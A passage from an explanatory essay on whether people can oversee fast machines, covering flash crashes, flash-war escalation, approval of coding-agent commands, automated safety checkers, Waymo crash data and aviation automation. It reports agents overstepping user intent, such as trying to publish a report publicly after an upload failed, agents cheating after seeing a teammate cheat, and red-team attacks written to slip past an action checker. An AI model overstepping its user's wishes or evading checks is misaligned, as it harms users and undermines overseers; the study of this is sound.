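Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules instead. They examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four volatile months and found that 68% began with an "intermarket sweep order", which lets a broker trade at one exchange immediately as long as the broker also sends orders to fill the best displayed price at every other exchange. US rules protected only that best price, so the rest of the order could be filled at worse and worse prices at one exchange, even if others still had better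 ones. In October 2008 a burst of 58 trades, 57 of them from sweep orders, cut the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, and the price then recovered immediately.

A different rule could have prevented such a crash without slowing anyone down. Even so, Golub and colleagues suspect that high-frequency traders placed most of the orders, since ordinary investors have no access to this order type. They also found that the gap between buying and selling prices at the affected exchange averaged 0.46% in the minute before the crash and 1.32% in the minute after. A wider gap makes trading more expensive for everyone.

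Braun, Fiegen and colleagues tested the feedback explanation more directly in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017). Machines reacting to one another should move the price in many small steps, whereas one very large order should cause most of the move in a single step. Among 5,529 events in large US shares in 2007 and 2008, one order moved the price by at least 0.5% in nearly 60% of cases, and one order alone crossed the 0.8% threshold in 40–45%. A person could have placed any of those orders. The records gave times only to the second, too coarse to follow the fastest reactions, and in the 2018 journal version the researchers say more cautiously that most events are "not necessarily due to feedbacks". Feedback between machines might explain the remaining events, perhaps 40%, but nobody has shown that it did.

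Crashes that hit many shares at once are harder to attribute to one large order. Turiel and Aste looked for sudden price jumps in 300 shares on the Nasdaq exchange from 2017 to 2020. Jumps that affected fewer than five shares at a time mostly involved volatile, thinly traded companies. Jumps that affected more shares often included Microsoft and Apple, whose prices rarely jump on their own. Turiel and Aste suggest that firms active in many shares pulled out of all of them at once, perhaps because a loss in one had used up a firm-wide limit. High-frequency firms described limits of this kind after the 2010 crash. The price data don't show who traded, so Turiel and Aste's explanation is still a conjecture.

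Nearly all this research concerns programs that follow fairly simple rules. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* argues that the flash crashes are a reason to expect new systemic risks from more advanced AI, partly because interactions between algorithms already make markets hard to understand. An official inquiry into a sudden price swing in US government bonds in October 2014 had data on individual participants but could not find "a clear, single cause". Trading models that learn from similar data might all sell at the same moment, which would raise *g*, while the mistakes of more varied models might cancel out. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often once they had seen a teammate cheat, which suggests that language models can also act alike in a way that raises *g*.

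### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts activity when it crosses a set limit. The CME's rule applied when a cascade of standing sell orders would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then set a single price by auction, as it does at the start of each day, and normal trading resumed.

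Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, let alone agree on what to do. The pause could still help, because it stopped the loop and gave buy orders time to collect.

The events of 6 May suggest that this pause worked. Prices steadied immediately afterwards although the fund's program was still selling, probably because buyers came back. The low price might have brought them back anyway. Many mini flash crashes reverse too quickly for a halt to have made any difference, and Braun and colleagues found that a quarter had almost fully recovered after a single trade. But about 30% had recovered by less than a fifth even after dozens of trades, and we can't tell from one successful pause whether the E-mini would have recovered quickly without it.

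A halt in one market also does little to protect the markets linked to it. Individual shares hit their worst prices around and after the E-mini's pause, while they were still trading. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a share, but other exchanges did not follow it. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" made the disruption worse. Nanex disputed that the New York rule caused the crash. Duffy asked for consistent circuit breakers across markets, and regulators later limited how far share prices could move in a short time.

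Some economists want to slow the whole market slightly. Angel describes proposals to hold each order for a small random time, or to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions. No firm can slow down alone, because it would lose bargains to any trader who was even a nanosecond faster. Slower rules may not make crashes milder, though. When Jacob Leal and colleagues made their simulated fast traders leave unfilled orders in place for 20 minutes instead of one, flash crashes fell from 8.8 to one per run, but the average crash lasted 24 minutes instead of 14.

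### From flash crash to flash war

Some defence writers fear a similar loop between armed forces. In a "flash war", one side's automated system reacts to a move by the other, the other side's system reacts in turn, and the two are fighting before any commander has decided to. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, did much to popularise the comparison with the stock market, and stresses that war has no outside authority that could pause the fighting. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has written about the pressure of competition. A government that expects to lose quickly if it waits has a reason to let machines decide sooner, much as traders need to act before their rivals.

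Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait. One country programs its drones to jam any radar that locks on to them, and the other programs its drones to fire on anything that jams them. Both rules are defensive, but together they turn a radar lock into a shooting incident within seconds. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts as it intended but doesn't intend to escalate (NDU Press, 2023). In accidental escalation, the first event is unintended, as when a faulty sensor misidentifies a fishing boat as a warship. Speed makes both kinds more dangerous because nobody has time to radio the other side and explain.

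Machines could also make war more likely in ways that have little to do with speed. Besides flash wars, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* raises the worries that planners will rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they can't inspect, and that AI will change how governments judge the balance of power. Trusting a bad forecast is dangerous even when a general has months to make a decision.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the think tank RAND, describes a wargame that explored this idea. Players in a conventional conflict commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and chose how much autonomy to give them. They sometimes changed the autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse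 than people at understanding the signals rivals send in a crisis, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. Those signals provide negative feedback, so if machines miss them, the escalation can keep growing even when both governments want it to stop.

A wargame can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. The outcome depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about how the machines behave and on who is playing. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to replay the same crisis with slower machines and see whether the escalation disappeared. Later games, such as the one in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), have used AI players for the opposing sides, which raises different questions.

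The main objection to the flash-war argument is that most of a war is slow. Ships take days to cross an ocean, armies need fuel and ammunition, and in most countries political leaders decide whether to go to war. An escalation loop can't run faster than its slowest necessary step, so if every round requires a cabinet meeting, *n* stays small and people have hours or days to stop.

However, the first few rounds may not need any slow step. Drones, missile defences and cyber weapons that are already in place could do serious damage before ministers have met, and the ministers would then have to decide under pressure, with people dead and the public angry. The comparison with the stock market understates this danger, because the sinking of a ship can't be reversed the way the exchanges were able to cancel 20,000 bad trades.

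In the first minutes of a clash, fast machines could plausibly turn an incident into a skirmish, but turning the skirmish into a war would normally take further decisions by people, who can also decide not to escalate. How bad the skirmish gets depends heavily on what the machines are allowed to do without approval. If both countries in the strait allow their drones to jam but not to fire, the drones can't start anything worse than a jamming contest on their own.

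## Can people supervise a machine that acts faster than they do?

A rule that lets a drone jam signals but not fire leaves the more dangerous decision to a person, so it protects people only if that person decides well and in time. People can supervise a machine in three ways, and speed causes a different problem for each. They can approve each action before it happens, watch the machine work and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards.

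### Approving, watching and reviewing

An agent that must wait for approval can't run ahead of its supervisor, but the waiting slows it down. If an agent proposes a command every ten seconds and a developer takes 20 seconds to judge it, each command takes 30 seconds and the agent works at a third of its normal pace. Ten such agents at full pace would propose 60 commands a minute, enough to keep 20 developers busy. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, quotes the technology chief of the betting company DraftKings on the same problem: "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." The value of approval also depends on how many bad commands people catch.

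Watching a machine doesn't slow it, so the harm grows with both its speed and the supervisor's response time, as it did at Knight Capital. When people review afterwards, the response time depends mostly on how often they read the logs, which is how the false police tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for 72 days. Late review may be fine for a mistake someone can undo, but it doesn't protect against an irreversible action. Reviewers also need a record to read, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20% of 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents log or audit what their agents do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that after-the-fact supervision stops working as a way to manage risk once AI acts autonomously. It also points out that an AI's explanation of its own decision may have nothing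 to do with the real cause, so even a complete log can leave a reviewer unsure why the AI acted.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a supervisor must get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. The supervisor also needs the authority and skill to step in, and a way to do so that still works by then. If any of these is missing, the supervisor carries the responsibility without being able to prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time supervision may be impossible for systems made of many interacting agents.

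As developers gain experience with a coding agent, they tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that share rises to over 40%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. So experienced users are still paying some attention, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt soon enough.

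### What drivers and pilots do

Engineers were studying how people take over from machines long before AI agents existed. Some cars drive themselves in good conditions and ask the driver to take over when they can't cope. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. Takeover time is measured from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79. A warning timed for the average driver therefore comes too late for drivers who take much longer.

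Earlier warnings help up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again if the warning comes needlessly early, and drivers may take it for a false alarm. Warnings can also come too late. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars warned the driver only about half a second before they left their lane.

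These cars go no faster than cars that people drive themselves. Drivers take over slowly because they have stopped watching the road, so automation can lengthen the response time *T* without changing the rate of harm *r*.

Pilots have a related problem, *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a system because it is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems the automation had missed, or followed its wrong prompts. The error rate was around 55%, even though the pilots had in front of them the information they needed to catch the mistake. Gaube and colleagues write that people are also poorly suited to long periods of passive watching because they can't stay vigilant.

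### One dangerous command per person

Claude Code used to require users' approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision.

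Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers refused 143 of them (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

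Anthropic also counted the cases in which the person and the checker disagreed, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the checker and a typical person to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the checker alone. People refused 14.6% of the commands the checker blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, perhaps because some of the commands looked harmless to both.

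Anthropic's records of real use show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and 62% have either switched permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

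These figures need care, because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a destructive command would not have harmed their work. A developer guarding a company's only database would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody knows how much more. The experiment didn't measure false alarms either, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does report that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

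The comparison of real sessions was not randomised, so people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who approve by hand, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. If they flag many harmless sessions in auto mode, for example, the 2.4% will look low whether or not auto mode is safer. The 97% approval rate is also weak evidence, because most requests are for routine commands and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

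Other researchers have found similar but less extreme habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

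Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the requests were few and in plain language, and more than a third of them overreached. Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

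### Speed, volume or boredom?

Speed can't directly explain why the testers missed so much, because the agent waited for their answer. Tiredness during the session can't explain most of it either. If testers had kept up their early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 143, and the extra 36 are 4% of the 910 they missed. Even early in the session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, though they may have arrived already bored with such requests from their normal work.

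One likely reason people approve harmful commands is that approval requests give them little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show only a one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever the script contains. The same study examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and 31 involved a request that didn't show what the command would do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes an agent makes are less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps because they have something concrete to check.

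Reviewers probably also become less careful when they expect requests to be safe. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and is rarely reminded to look harder. A high volume of requests makes this worse, since each careful check takes time and nearly always turns out to be unnecessary.

Yan's experiment offers a small test of whether people supervise better when they have fewer requests to review. In a second group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and left ten for the person, including all seven that went too far. These people spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with about 8 seconds in the group that saw all 18, but they blocked slightly fewer of the actions that went too far (53.9%). The cut from 18 requests to ten may be too small to show what happens when someone faces hundreds.

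Speed still matters indirectly, because a faster agent sends more requests in the same time. A developer gets fifty requests in under an hour if they arrive every minute, but over a full working day if they arrive every ten minutes. Nobody seems to have compared these two paces with everything else held fixed, and the slower one might leave people fresher or just more bored. When people approve each action, the known failures come mainly from poor information, low expectations and the volume of requests.

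### Can an automated checker take over?

If people can't keep up with a machine's actions and approve them carelessly, a machine could check the routine actions and leave people to review the plans and the irreversible steps. Anthropic's system partly does this. File reads and edits inside the project folder run without a check, because they change nothing or are easy to undo. A fast filter checks the rest and gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning step by step. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user.

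The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left the explanations out so that a persuasive but wrong justification couldn't sway the verdict. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the checker's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

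In the earlier version, the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a batch of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an early version on requests that were ambiguous in this way, and found that some unauthorised actions got through.

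The testers approved 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the 116 the checker approved, but agents also work faster when they don't have to wait for approval. If agents did eight times as much work in auto mode and proposed dangerous commands at the same rate, about as many would get through as before. Anthropic reports that teams on auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, so on these numbers the checker would still let far fewer dangerous commands through. The difference would shrink if companies used the time saved to run many more agents.

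A harder problem is that a checker may share the blind spots of the agents it checks. The earlier checker ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, so it probably learned from much of the same data as those agents. When an agent misjudges what a command will do, as PocketOS's agent did with a storage volume, a similar model may misjudge it too. The 89% figure is weak evidence about this problem because researchers inserted the commands instead of letting the agent choose them. The 52 real cases are better evidence, and the miss rate there was higher. But Anthropic found those cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any mistake that nobody noticed. A better test would run several companies' agents under several companies' checkers and measure whether a checker misses more mistakes when the agent comes from the same company.

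Outside testing has improved the system. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the checker, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic made changes and 7% afterwards. Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that a checker is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence. He doubts that any checker could recognise a harmful software package with an innocent name, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

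People do seem to pay attention when they review plans, since they reject many of them. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, and an agent can cause harm after it departs from the plan. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The checker blocked the attempt, but someone who had approved "upload the report" would have had no chance to object.

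A system that asks people only about irreversible steps must first identify those steps correctly. Yan built a tool that used a language model to sort software functions by what they do, such as deleting things or spending money. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one category, the tool let through 14% of the functions in that category. People must then refuse the bad steps, and in Yan's second group they approved 46% of the overstepping actions even though the model had brought every one to their attention. Letting people set their own rules in advance worked no better. People who did so chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions that reached them.

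Making fewer steps irreversible may help more. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the computer, has a model check what changed, and undoes the change if the model rejects it. On two sets of test tasks, Caper allowed fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems. It also helps with approval requests that don't show what a command will do, because the effects of a command like `python3 setup.py` can be seen once it has run. But rolling back the copy can't undo an e-mail or a bank transfer, so those still need a decision beforehand.

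Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense only if the reviewers are much better than the average tester, for instance because they know the system and see few requests. The World Economic Forum article warns that such reviewers may become scarce, because reviewing an AI's work gives less practice than doing the work. It suggests regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

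### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises the list. A coding agent at an ordinary business would probably fall outside it. The rule itself is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

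- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

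Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a company could meet it with automated checks and a well-placed stop button. It also doesn't set a response time or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supervisor as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would hardly count as effective, but the article gives no test for identifying such a supervisor. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that being "aware" of automation bias may not help much.

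None of this applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028.

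## When does machine speed prevent harm?

Rules on human oversight assume that a person has time to act. When a child runs into the road or a jet is seconds from a hillside, nobody has time, and a machine that waited for approval would act too late to help. Researchers have years of evidence from cars, aircraft and computer networks about fast machines in such situations, including cases where the machine made things worse.

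### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, was written by Waymo researchers and covers 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. At the average human rate, drivers covering that distance in the same areas would have had about 1,023 crashes in which someone was hurt. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 82% fewer. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the human rate.

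| Crashes in which someone was hurt | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo bases its human baseline on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. It then raises the number of injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. Both adjustments generally raise the human crash rate. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes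 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, reached a similar result using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 736 crash reports filed by operators of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor crashes until June 2025, so the researchers kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 159 crashes, including 64 involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate overall, 76% below it in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was about the same as the human rate, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

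The studies differ most in their estimates of how often human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and got 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's adjusted baseline is 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo's injury rate for the city would be 47% lower than even the smaller figure, so its cars do better than human drivers on both baselines, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline.

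Empty taxis also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt, which is a real benefit but doesn't show better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes reported by every US operator and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about two fifths of the gap.

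Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's total of zero could easily be luck. The results also don't show how safe other companies' vehicles are. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that by December 2025 only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. US law requires operators to report crashes but not miles driven.

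### Quick, or just sober?

Waymo's software reacts quickly, but it also never drinks, texts, falls asleep or loses its temper. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who contrasts the cars with people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention" but doesn't mention reflexes. Drunk driving can't explain the whole difference in crash rates, since drunk drivers are involved in only about 30% of US road deaths.

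Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would help, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo explains that crash records give some information about drunk drivers who crash, but the miles people drive drunk without crashing are much harder to estimate. Anger is even harder to study, because a police report may record that a driver ran a red light but usually not whether the driver was angry.

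Crash simulations give a partial answer. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. The model's response times come from data on people, so it reacts no faster than a human. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, Waymo substituted this model for the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it removed 84% of the serious-injury risk. Waymo reported that its own software removed 93% in the same crashes.

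If these figures are right, a sober, attentive driver with human reaction times could achieve about nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth would come from faster reactions and the software's other advantages, such as sensors that cover every direction at once. That tenth still matters, because less than half as much risk remained with the software as with the model driver. The simulation may also overstate what a sober, attentive person could achieve, because Waymo simulated the model driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, then kept the best result. A real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome.

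The types of crash Waymo avoids support the same conclusion. When a car hits a pole, there is often no other road user to react to, so the 97% fall in single-vehicle crashes probably owes more to attention, sobriety and moderate speed than to reflexes. Rear-end crashes are a better test of reaction time, because the driver behind has to notice that the car ahead is braking. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that estimate is based on two crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 63% to 98%. Other drivers, whose reaction times Waymo's computer can't shorten, hit Waymos from behind only 40% less often, and perhaps no less often at all.

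Jang also found that driverless cars had stopped before the impact in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. They may have braked in time to reduce the force of the impact, or they may have been waiting in traffic. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas for human drivers the numbers are equal. Scanlon and colleagues distrust such ratios for driverless cars, because a car that drives differently may also get hit more or less often. If driverless cars brake abruptly, for example, more people will run into them, and the ratio will make them look better than they are.

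Automatic emergency braking comes much closer to changing one thing at a time, because an ordinary person drives the car until the last moment. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with no system, and for cars that could also brake automatically the reduction was 50%. Both systems monitor the road continuously, but only the second can act without waiting for the driver. On these figures, automatic braking prevents nearly a third of the crashes that would remain with a warning alone. In some of those crashes the driver would have reacted too late, and in others not at all.

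Quick braking can make a crash less severe, but it only partly makes up for poor judgement about how fast to drive. Early in 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so by Waymo's account the car hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver. But a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 past a school where children were arriving.

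### Three systems in the air

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn may have only seconds before the jet hits the ground. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to crash, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved at least ten pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016 and went into a steep dive while his instructor called to him over the radio.

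The system acts only at the last moment, when a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up already. Many F-16 missions involve deliberately flying low, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. The machine's speed also gives the pilot more freedom, because a system that needed five seconds to pull up would have to step in much earlier and much more often.

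Airliners have a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gives pilots instructions but normally leaves the flying to them. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS units exchange signals so one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.

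The cargo crew obeyed TCAS. The Russian crew kept following the controller, who didn't know what TCAS had ordered and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

If the Russian crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. The controller's plan might also have worked if the cargo jet had stayed level. The collision happened about 1,100 feet below the original altitude, so the airliner would probably have passed about that far beneath the cargo jet. The aircraft collided because the Russian crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed TCAS. German investigators blamed the controller's late instruction and the Russian crew's decision to follow it, but also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators then clarified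 that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Giving the faster system priority makes sense because TCAS receives data directly from both aircraft and coordinates its two orders, while a controller may learn of those orders only when a pilot reports them.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main counterexample. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, starting again about five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. The aircraft then crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another bad sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

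MCAS was not especially fast. Each push could last about nine seconds, long enough for a pilot to notice and resist it. It was dangerous because it relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two, and because it kept acting after the pilots had counteracted it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. A US congressional inquiry found in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. In terms of the harm-rate model, Boeing had underestimated the response time *T*.

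Pilots could stop MCAS if they understood what was happening. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the motor that MCAS controlled. That flight landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves. Boeing later redesigned MCAS without needing to make it slower. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it back up.

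### Attackers and defenders at machine speed

In computer security, attackers and defenders both use machines and can react to each other. At a conference in March 2026, Francis deSousa of Google Cloud said that "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to others, had fallen from over ten minutes to under 30 seconds. Witts (2026) reports in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* that deSousa concluded only AI can defend against AI. Google sells automated defences, and the 30-second figure probably describes the fastest attacks more than typical ones. The security company CrowdStrike reported an average of 48 minutes for 2024 and a fastest time of 51 seconds. A team that needs ten minutes to respond could have contained an average intruder that year, but not the fastest.

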